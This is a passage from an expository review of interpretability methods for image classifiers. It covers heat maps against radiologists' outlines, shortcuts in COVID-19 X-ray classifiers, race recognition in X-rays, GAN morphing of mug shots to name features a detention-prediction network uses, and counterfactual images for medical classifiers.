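The benchmark averages the alignment of all the groups that contain a given pixel, then averages the results over all pixels. On the surgical images, treating the whole picture as one group scored 0.46, higher than the best method for dividing it up, which scored 0.36. This is because the alignment of the whole picture is the share of it that the largest expert region covers. A group can therefore score well without giving any information about what a model used.

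Jin and colleagues also give an example that shows how the score could penalise a faithful explanation. In a dataset of online comments labelled by emotion, "puppy" might occur more often in joyful comments, although people can also write about puppies when they are angry or sad. The benchmark's expert criterion favours words related to emotion, so if a classifier had learned to rely on "puppy", a faithful explanation would have to include it and could lose points.

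A successor, *T-FIX* (2025), covers the explanations that language models write in seven fields, and describes these explanations' alignment with experts as "orthogonal" to the accuracy of the models' predictions. A low alignment score cannot show whether a model reached its answer in an unusual way or reached it in an ordinary way but explained it badly.

### Testing plausibility before fidelity

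In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose testing explanations in medical devices against four criteria, in a fixed order. An explanation should stay similar when the input changes slightly (consistency), match experts' annotations (plausibility), reflect how the model works (fidelity) and help doctors with their task (usefulness). The researchers put plausibility before fidelity because an implausible explanation may offer no meaningful insight, however closely it reflects the model.

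Their example shows the risk in this order. A flawed classifier uses information in the image background to distinguish sick from healthy patients, and a heat map correctly marks that information. If a developer rejected the map as implausible, the flaw might go unnoticed. Lago and colleagues say that the two criteria should be evaluated independently, and they set no pass marks, but they also want methods to pass both before doctors try them.

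Their main reason for the order is to save doctors' time by screening out poor explanations before the final stage. This does not require testing plausibility before fidelity, because plausibility tests usually need expert annotations, while many fidelity tests need only the model and its data. One fidelity test scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether the explanation changes. The chi-squared ranking of ECG features would fail this test because it would not change. Another test applies the explanation method to a transparent model. For example, an analyst could build an ECG model that uses only QRS duration and check whether SHAP or LIME still assigns importance to T waves.

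Lago and colleagues tried their first three criteria on 150 simulated mammograms, half of which had a lesion at a known position. Of two heat-map methods, the one that matched the lesions better also did better on fidelity. Agreement with the correct location is more informative here than in the ECG study, because a model that detects simulated lesions accurately probably has little else to use. But a comparison of only two methods cannot show that plausibility generally predicts fidelity.

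Researchers can also test whether an attribution falls on the expected part of the ECG trace and, separately, how the model responds when parts of the trace are degraded. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods on ECG models, using two measures of the first kind and one of the second. Grad-CAM came out well ahead of the other methods.

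## Chest X-ray classifiers, radiologists' outlines and heat maps

Radiologists can outline where a disease appears on a chest X-ray. A heat map marks the regions that a classifier's prediction supposedly depended on, so researchers can overlay the two and measure how well they match. Grad-CAM, which did best on ECG traces, is also commonly used on X-rays.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

An image network passes the picture through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, which show how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives each detector a weight:

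αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of detector k at position (i, j), and s is the network's score for the disease. The weight is large if a stronger response from the detector would raise the score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose two detectors have weights of 2 and −1. Where the first has a value of 3 and the second a value of 1, the heat is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where the values are 0 and 4, the total is −4. The map doesn't show negative totals, so it leaves out regions that counted against the disease.

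Finally, software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray. A typical grid has 14 × 14 cells and a typical X-ray has about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers a square about 140 pixels wide, and the map cannot show finer detail.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers at Stanford University built a benchmark called CheXlocalize to measure how well heat maps match radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a pacemaker, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts' outlines match each other. All five knew which findings were present and only had to show where.

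The researchers trained networks of three designs and tried seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They turned each map into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. They scored each outline's overlap with the answer key as the area the two share divided by the area covered by either, the same ratio that Jin and colleagues use.

If a finding covers 1% of the image and the map marks a region of 4% that contains it, the overlap is 0.25. The researchers therefore also measured the hit rate, how often the hottest pixel in the map falls inside the answer key's outline. For comparison, the three radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding.

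Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists on both measures.

| Grad-CAM compared with the three radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average shortfall | 24% | 29% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the widest gap | 76% | 66% |

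The radiologists' highest average overlap for any finding was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice theirs. Radiologists often disagree about where such hazy areas end, which probably lowered their score.

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape, as expected from its coarse grid. But the grid doesn't easily explain the results for pacemakers, tubes and other devices. The network detected devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's hottest pixel fell on a device only 36% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists' points. The network may have recognised patients with devices partly from something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place.

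Overlap was also higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The researchers suggest that heat maps may be safer to use for confident predictions. However, for this analysis they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off. This set the overlap to zero for unconfident predictions, which produced some of the correlation.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

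The CheXlocalize researchers acknowledge that a low score cannot show whether the network relied on an irrelevant part of the X-ray or the heat map misrepresented the network. They consider an inaccurate map of a sound network the worst case, because a hospital could reject the network because of the map.

A heat map can accurately show what a sound network uses and still match a radiologist's outline poorly, because a network can recognise a disease without using the whole affected area. It might detect an enlarged heart from the position of one edge, while the radiologist outlines the whole heart. A good match does not prove that the map is accurate, because hearts are in much the same place on every frontal X-ray. A map that always marked that place would score well on enlarged hearts without containing any information about the network.

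Researchers can check whether a heat map depends on a network's weights without asking a radiologist. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others proposed a "sanity check" that scrambles the weights to see whether the map changes, and tried it on several heat-map methods. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed and looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges. Such a program's output could still overlap well with a radiologist's outline of a heart. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but it could still depend on them in the wrong way.

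*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a more recent study, compares Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines on 912 images and reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. These figures are far better than those for lung lesions on X-rays, but they don't show that Grad-CAM has become more accurate on X-rays. A CT image shows a slice through the chest, so the ribs and heart don't lie over the tumour.

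In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a nine-category chest X-ray classifier. They rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average and saw attention to image artefacts in 9% of them. All the maps came from correct predictions, so the review excluded the classifier's mistakes, where heat maps might have been most informative.

To find out whether a marked region matters, someone has to change it and run the model again.

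### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) for a kind of classifier that many groups built early in the pandemic. These groups had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so they often took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

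The researchers trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one hospital. The researchers expected the second dataset to be safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the X-ray beam had entered from the front of the body in 58% of its positive images, compared with about 5% of its negative images.

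DeGrave and colleagues then tested the networks on new images. On images from the same sources as the training data, the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995, depending on the training set. On images from the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

A fall like this does not prove that a network used shortcuts, and the researchers tested two other explanations. The networks might have been too complex to work well on images from new hospitals, but the gap remained with simpler ones. The published images might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

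They next used three techniques to find out what the classifiers had learned. The first was Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of people without COVID-19. The second used a pair of image-generating networks, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. For the third, they edited X-rays by hand and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

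| Feature | Heat maps | Generated images | Edits by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters marking the patient's left or right side | Often marked | Often added or removed | Changed the prediction |
| Arrows and other annotations | Marked | Often added or removed | – |
| Borders of the image | Marked | Made lighter or darker | – |
| Position of the shoulders | Often marked | – | Changed the prediction |
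| Diaphragm and outline of the heart | Marked | – | – |
| Lungs | Sometimes marked | Made lighter or darker | – |

Only the last row contains the evidence that radiologists mainly use. They do not routinely look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, and the researchers think the networks used these areas to detect how the patient had been positioned.

The edited X-rays give the most direct evidence of which features the classifier relies on. In one example, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from a predicted probability of COVID-19 of about one in a million to almost 50%. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. Moving the shoulders of another negative image to its top corners raised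 the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

Because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Very few of them changed the output as much as the markers did. The evidence is weaker for features that nobody edited. A heat map that marks the diaphragm gives a reason to suspect that the classifier uses it. The generated images show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but a particular classifier may not use those differences. The classifiers did assign most generated images to the new class, but each image contained several changes at once, so it is unclear which ones mattered. Physicians who compare altered images of moles face the same difficulty.

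Testing at a second hospital would not have caught every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had entered from the front, about as well on outside images as on familiar ones. A classifier can use either feature in both places if that feature is associated with COVID-19 in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They inferred this from the loss of accuracy and the shortcuts that carried over, and did not measure how much the lungs contributed. Their heat maps and generated images suggest that the networks could learn some real signs.

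A radiologist could not have told from knowledge of COVID-19 that a classifier used the side markers. Knowing how the images were collected would have helped more, and the researchers ask that datasets include these details so that specialists can predict likely shortcuts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can separate positive from negative X-rays, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. By this test, COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained both sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. One of those three was the source of the positive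 Spanish images, so a collection without these shortcuts can still produce others when someone combines it with negative images from elsewhere. The test measures how well a property predicts the label, not whether a given classifier relies on it.

### Recognising race in medical images

The COVID-19 researchers could see the side markers, so they could edit them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a prediction for which nobody could find the feature. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, each with between about 53,000 and 91,000 patients. For identifying Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two. Networks trained on other kinds of image reached an AUC of 0.92 for neck X-rays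 and 0.81 for mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues report that radiologists generally believe it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from such images, but they do not present this as a result of testing radiologists. They then examined features that might explain the networks' success. In some tests they predicted race from the suspected feature alone, and in others they removed the feature from the images or held it constant.

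| Suspected feature | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from it alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from the recorded labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Use only X-rays with no disease found | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
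| Average brightness of tissue | Predict race from it alone | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predict race from all of them together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these features comes close to explaining the networks' performance. The networks also did about equally well for men and women and for different age groups, and still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

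Some of the tests are less conclusive than they appear. Recorded diagnoses are a crude summary of an X-ray, and a network might detect details of a disease that the labels leave out. The researchers also could not check whether some bone remained after they removed the brightest areas. When they trained a network on data in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may have contributed more than the other tests indicated, or the AUC may have been lower because balancing the groups left fewer images for training. The researchers accept that a combination of these features and others could explain part of the result.

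Degrading the images did not isolate the feature either. At 160 × 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks predicted better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

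No region stood out consistently in the heat maps, and the researchers call this line of investigation "non-contributory". When they covered the regions that the maps had marked, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher. The marked regions therefore held some of the information, but other regions held it too. In most cases, a network given only one-ninth of the X-ray did almost as well as one given all of it, so one part can substitute for another, as with the two blood pressure readings.

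A heat map also shows only where in an image a network found the features it used, not what those features were. If the network relied on the texture of the whole image, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the whole image, and a radiologist would learn very little from it.

Gichoya and colleagues warn that diagnostic models could use the same information and treat racial groups differently. Earlier research had found that X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black patients, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest recognition of race as a possible cause. But their networks were trained to predict race, which shows that the images contain the information, not that a network trained to detect pneumonia relies on it. Editing the images, as was done to expose the side markers, would show whether it does, but nobody knows which features to edit.

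Later work has produced mixed results on other kinds of data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the information is not confined to images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and held up poorly elsewhere. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success with race to known differences between the patient groups, which the networks could detect and use as a stand-in for race. Heart ultrasounds may contain less information about race than X-rays do, so this finding does not overturn the X-ray result. It suggests that the explanation depends on the type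 of image, and that for some types known differences between patient groups may be enough.

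## Public defenders and a model of which defendants judges jail

The networks that recognised race used features of the X-rays that nobody could name. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method for naming such features. They apply it to a network that predicts from a photograph of a defendant's face whether a judge will jail the defendant. They also ask people who work in the courts what judges respond to.

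### Predicting a judge's decision from a face

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020, along with the mug shots the sheriff's office posts online. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

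The researchers trained one model on the current charge, criminal record, age and gender, and a neural network on only the pixels of the mug shot. The two combined had an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone had an AUC of 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network alone achieved about 45% of the combined model's improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). By another common measure, its share is about a quarter. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

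The network is a model of human decisions, like the equations that psychologists fit to doctors' prescriptions. It predicts what judges do, not whether defendants will commit crimes. Its accuracy does not prove that judges respond to faces, because a defendant's appearance may be correlated with something else the judge learns at the hearing.

### How much familiar features explain

The network might have picked up only features that researchers already knew about. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

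That list could still leave out something people notice, so the researchers showed other workers pairs of mug shots and asked them which of the two defendants the judge had jailed and which the judge had released. The defendants in each pair had the same gender and race and were close in age. The workers earned a bonus for each correct answer and saw the right answer after every pair, but they were right only 51.4% of the time.

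The researchers then fitted linear equations to the network's predictions, adding features in stages. The last two rows of the table contain features they discovered later by the method described below.

| Features in the equation | Share of the variation in the network's predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Adding age, race and skin tone | 20.4% |
| Adding the four psychological traits | 22.0% |
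| Adding the workers' guesses | 22.3% |
| Adding how well-groomed the person looks | 23.6% |
| Adding how heavy-faced the person looks | 27.3% |

Known features explain 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone accounts for most of that. The network was also relying on something else in the photographs that was related to judges' decisions, so the rest of the variation was not just noise. The network's predictions explained 3.3% of the variation in the judges' actual decisions, compared with 1.6% for demographics and the psychological traits together. The predictions also remained almost as strongly related to the decisions when the researchers controlled for all the known features, including the workers' guesses.

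A heat map was little help in finding the feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates a person's age, which people can easily judge, and the map marked almost the whole face. Even a map that marked only the beard would not show whether a longer or shorter beard raises the prediction.

### Morphing a face

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to change for the model's output to change. The obvious way to make one, altering each pixel according to the gradient of the prediction, fails because very few combinations of pixels look like a face. When Ludwig and Mullainathan altered a photograph this way to raise the predicted age of the person in it, the prediction changed but the result no longer looked like a real face.

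They solved this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The other is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real mug shots. As both improve, the generator's images become harder to tell from real ones. A well-trained generator also produces similar faces from similar lists of numbers.

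To morph a face, the analyst starts with a random z and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the predicted probability of jail fastest. In outline, each step is

new z = z + η · ∂m(G(z))/∂z

where m is the detention network's prediction for an image and η sets the size of the step. Subtracting the second term instead lowers the prediction. Because the analyst changes z and not the pixels themselves, every image along the way should still look like a mug shot. It takes hundreds of steps to finish a morph. In one example, the faces at the two ends of the series had predicted probabilities of 13% and 41%.

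A morphed pair differs in far fewer ways than two real defendants, most of whose differences are irrelevant to the prediction. The morphs are also more closely tied to one model than the generated X-rays in the COVID-19 study, because the detention network's gradient guides every change.

### Naming the difference

To avoid reading their own ideas into the morphs, as people do with inkblots, the researchers asked online workers to interpret them and checked whether the workers agreed.

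The researchers first tested the procedure on age. Workers looked at pairs of faces morphed by predicted age. They were not told what differed, but learned from feedback to pick the face with more of the hidden feature. They picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their comments on the difference were about age or hair colour.

The researchers then showed 54 workers 50 pairs each, morphed by the predicted probability of jail. The workers' accuracy was little better than chance at first but reached 67% after 30 pairs.

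The rise from 51.4% on real pairs to 67% on morphed pairs somewhat exaggerates how much the morphs helped, because the two tasks were scored against different answers. For real pairs, the right answer was the judge's decision, which is hard to predict. Even the network, with its AUC of 0.625, would choose correctly in only about 62.5% of randomly drawn pairs. Synthetic people never appear before a judge, so the right answer for a morphed pair was the network's own prediction. Someone who had learned exactly what the network relies on would therefore score 100% on the morphed pairs but no higher than the network on the real ones.

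When asked what differed between the faces, workers used words such as "shaved", "cleaner", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories and found that nearly 40% of workers had described how well-groomed the person looked. The better-groomed face had the lower predicted chance of jail. This agreement did not depend on workers having seen the same pictures. Among workers who shared fewer than half of their pairs with someone who had named grooming, 31% named it too, compared with 35% of all workers by the same count.

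To find a second feature, the researchers needed morphs in which grooming stayed the same. They matched each jailed defendant in the training data with a released one who had the same grooming score and skin tone, and trained a new detention network on the matched cases. Grooming could not help this network tell the two groups apart, so morphs made with its gradient should change other features. The researchers did not hold grooming constant at every step of a morph because they would have had to estimate each intermediate face's grooming score with another model, whose errors would have built up over hundreds of steps. When 52 workers looked at the new morphs, about 22% of their comments described how wide, round or full the face was. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced", and fuller faces had a lower predicted chance of jail.

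### Checking the names against the model

Even if many people agree on a name for a feature, that name might not describe what the network responds to. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 343 other workers to rate real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and did the same for heaviness of face. They then compared the ratings with the original network's predictions.

Grooming alone explained 2.5% of the variation in the predictions, and heaviness of face alone explained 3.8%. The predicted chance of jail fell by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in grooming and by 2.2 points for each standard deviation increase in heaviness. The grooming figures probably understate the relationship, because two workers' ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14, and averaging about 11 ratings per face removes only part of that noise.

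Together, the two features raise the explained share from 22.3% to 27.3%. This increase is more than everything else except gender contributes, but nearly three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the procedure could be repeated to find more features, but they don't know how many times, because finding matched defendants becomes harder with every feature held constant.

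The ratings show that the network's predictions vary with grooming across real photographs, but the network might be relying on something else that correlates with grooming. Morphing the images did change the predictions, but each morph altered several things at once. A more direct test would be to change only the grooming of a face and run the network again.

It is also uncertain whether these features influence judges. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced quarter. These differences remained after controlling for apparent drug use, mental illness or poverty. In an experiment, online workers acted as judges and saw faces morphed at random to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. With the charge and criminal record held constant,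 the workers were more likely to jail the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. The workers were not judges, however, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle whether appearance changes real decisions.

### What court practitioners said

Online workers know little about courts, but people with more experience of them might already have known about these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who regularly deal with the consequences of judges' decisions about whom to jail.

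The public defenders were first asked an open question about how judges decide whom to jail before trial. They talked about defendants' criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law, and judges' failure to appreciate the social circumstances behind a record. None of them mentioned any aspect of a defendant's appearance other than race.

Next, the practitioners looked at pairs of real mug shots and said which defendant they thought the judge had jailed. The two people in each pair had the same gender and race, but only one had been jailed. The practitioners made 360 forecasts. The researchers then asked them what about a defendant's appearance matters to judges. A few answers mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but other features came up much more often.

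The table shows how well the practitioners' guesses and the network's predictions matched the judges' decisions in these cases. R² is the share of variation that an equation explains, here adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Used to predict the judge's decision | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' guesses | 0.0165 | 0.572 |
| Network's prediction | 0.0166 | 0.576 |
| Guesses and network together | 0.0338 | 0.607 |
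| Grooming and heaviness of face | 0.0131 | 0.577 |
| Guesses, grooming and heaviness together | 0.0246 | 0.602 |

The practitioners predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did, and their guesses were nearly four times as strongly related to those decisions as the online workers' guesses. The R² values are tiny because faces explain only a small part of a judge's decision.

The third row shows whether the practitioners and the network were using the same information. If two predictors each have a correlation of r with the outcome and a correlation of ρ with each other, then together they explain

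R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

Combining the practitioners' guesses with the network's predictions would leave R² at about 0.0165 if the two were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), and would double it to about 0.033 if they were uncorrelated (ρ = 0). The actual R² was 0.0338, which implies a correlation very close to zero, so what the practitioners noticed in the faces had little to do with what the network used.

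The near-tie in accuracy is uncertain because, with only 360 forecasts, either R² could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.06. The matched pairs also put the network at a disadvantage, because it could not use gender, the known feature most closely related to its predictions, to tell the two defendants apart. This may be why its AUC was 0.576 here and 0.625 on the full set of test cases. The finding that the signals are largely separate is firmer, because 360 cases are enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.1.

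Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that even experts had no knowledge of the two features, tacit or otherwise, but the last row of the table gives some reason for caution. If the practitioners' guesses had been unrelated to grooming and heaviness of face, the combined R² would have been about 0.0296, the sum of the separate values, instead of 0.0246. The researchers consider the difference small, but it is in the direction expected if some practitioners considered grooming, as a few of them said they did.

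### Forecasting judges without knowing the model

Someone can predict an outcome as well as a model does without understanding the model, because two equally accurate forecasters can rely on different features. A public defender might, for example, notice signs of fear or exhaustion that judges respond to, while the network relies on the length of a defendant's beard. If she assumed that the network used the same features she did, her good record at forecasting judges would make her mistaken account of the network sound more convincing.

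Someone can also know what drives a model without being able to forecast the outcome. A worker might correctly learn from the morphs that the network predicts a lower chance of jail for well-groomed, heavy-faced defendants. This would hardly help her predict what a real judge will decide, because the two features together explain only 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions.

The practitioners' spoken answers were to a question about judges, not about the network. "Prior record" was probably a good answer to that question, since criminal records do seem to matter to judges, and the model that included the charge and record was far more accurate than the face alone. But it can still be wrong about the network, whose only input was a photograph and which could not use a criminal record except through traces in a person's appearance. The practitioners also didn't mention grooming in reply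 to the first question, but this is weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence, since the question did not mention appearance and people often can't say what influences their own judgements.

Testing what practitioners know about the network would require different questions. A researcher could show them real mug shots, ask which face the network scores higher, and check their answers against its output. She could also show them the morphed pairs. The people who named grooming were online workers with no particular knowledge of courts, and they succeeded because they had images that showed how the network's output changes. Legal experience might help someone explain why judges would favour a tidy defendant, much as the pneumonia doctors explained the asthma rule, but they would still need evidence about the model.

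### The objection to image generators

Morphing depends on a second neural network, the generator, which is as hard to inspect as the classifier. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another. An altered image may reflect the classifier, the generator's tendencies or chance in the search, and a viewer cannot easily tell which.

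One version of this objection is that the generator limits what a morph can change. If it never learned to draw scars, no morph will show a scar, even if the detention network relies on them. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept this, writing that the procedure is "only as complete as the GAN is expressive". They answer that morphing will probably show a feature if the generator can express it and the network depends on it, and they report that their generator scores well on standard quality measures. This is a reasonable defence of the features they found, but it cannot show which features they missed. Some of the unexplained variation may come from features that the generator can't draw, or that people can see but have no word for.

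A generator can also change features together because they occur together in its training photographs. Suppose the detention network relies only on beards, but men with untidy beards usually have untidy hair. The generator may then change the hair along with the beard, and workers will say the person looks "scruffy".

Rating real mug shots protects against part of this problem. If the generator had invented a difference that was irrelevant to the network, the ratings of real faces would not have matched the network's predictions. But this check would not catch the beard example, because a man with an untidy beard also gets a low score for grooming. "Well-groomed" may therefore be broader than what the network uses. The researchers had a similar problem with skin tone, which was correlated with grooming, so they held both constant in the second round.

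Working without a generator has drawbacks too, because people can't name a difference in an image that no longer looks like a face. The physicians in the next section also worked from generated images.

### Counterfactual images without a generator

Kelly and colleagues propose a method that uses only the classifier and a set of existing images. Suppose a classifier has labelled a brain scan "no tumour", and a doctor wants to know what would have changed the label. The method first searches a reference set, such as the training data, for the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour".

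For each scan in the reference set, the researchers have already worked out which pixels the "tumour" label depends on by covering different parts of the scan, running the classifier on each version, and narrowing down the parts that matter. In the version of the method that worked best, they looked for a small set of pixels that produces the label when everything else is covered, and whose removal from the full scan changes the label.

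The program then marks a small rectangle on the doctor's scan, either where the important pixels lay in the reference scan or where the doctor chooses. It moves the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value among the important pixels, then runs the classifier again. If the label does not change, it takes more steps, and if these fail, it tries a larger rectangle. It stops when the label changes or the scan has changed too much, then smooths the edges of the altered area.

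The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled healthy. They counted a result as a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. On a distance measure designed to match how people perceive similarity, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a limit of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within a looser limit of 0.48. At low limits it did better than two other image generators, a GAN and a diffusion model. At higher limits, both generators succeeded more often on skin images, but they altered much of the picture.

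The GAN's results also support the objection to generators. Its altered images were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one change that worked on nearly every image. Such images would be little help in explaining why the classifier labelled a particular scan as it did. However, this GAN worked differently from Ludwig and Mullainathan's, and the comparison favours small changes, which the new method is designed to find.

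Even without the generator, the changes the program can find depend on the reference images, the value used to cover pixels and the shape of the rectangle. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a reference set with too little variety would limit the method. They do not require the altered area to look like disease, because the aim is to show what the classifier will label as a tumour, and it is important for a doctor to know if a meaningless smudge is enough.

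The method therefore suits questions about one place in an image, such as whether a change in a particular part of the brain would change the label. It is less suited to finding a feature like a heavy face, which involves the whole outline of the head and would not fit in a small rectangle. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

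## Dermatologists naming what changes a skin-cancer classifier's output

The researchers who exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers later joined two dermatologists to examine skin-cancer classifiers. In the preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) describe how a program altered pictures of skin until a classifier's output changed, and the dermatologists named the differences. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the audit, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School.

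### Rulers and ink marks

Doctors may photograph a mole with a ruler beside it to record its size, or after marking it with ink for surgery. If they do this more often for moles that worry them, a classifier can learn to treat the ruler or the ink as a sign of melanoma. In 2019, Winkler and others reported in *JAMA Dermatology* that surgical ink marks were associated with how well a neural network recognised melanoma.

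Researchers have to suspect that a visible feature, such as a ruler or an ink mark, might affect a classifier's output before they test for it. DeGrave and colleagues wanted a method that would also reveal features nobody had suspected.

### The five classifiers

| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Ordinary and dermoscopic |
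| ModelDerm | Academic classifier from 2018; a later version has European approval | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

Dermoscopic images come from an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The researchers examined every classifier on 20,260 dermoscopic images and 889 ordinary photographs. All the images showed either melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. The developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share their models.

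None of the five classifiers did well on another 282 photographs that were certainly absent from their training data. Their relative accuracy also varied between image sets, so the researchers suspected that the classifiers relied on different features.

### Making the pairs

For each classifier and each kind of image, the researchers trained a separate image generator, ten in all. From one original picture, a generator makes a version that the classifier calls benign and another that it calls malignant. If f is the classifier and G(x, t) is picture x altered to reach the output t, the training pushes the generator towards

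f(G(x, t)) ≈ t and G(G(x, t), f(x)) ≈ x

The first condition makes the alteration change the classifier's output as intended. The second requires that the generator can turn the altered picture back into the original, which makes it less likely to discard the original's details. As in the GAN that morphed mug shots, another network penalises pictures that do not look real.

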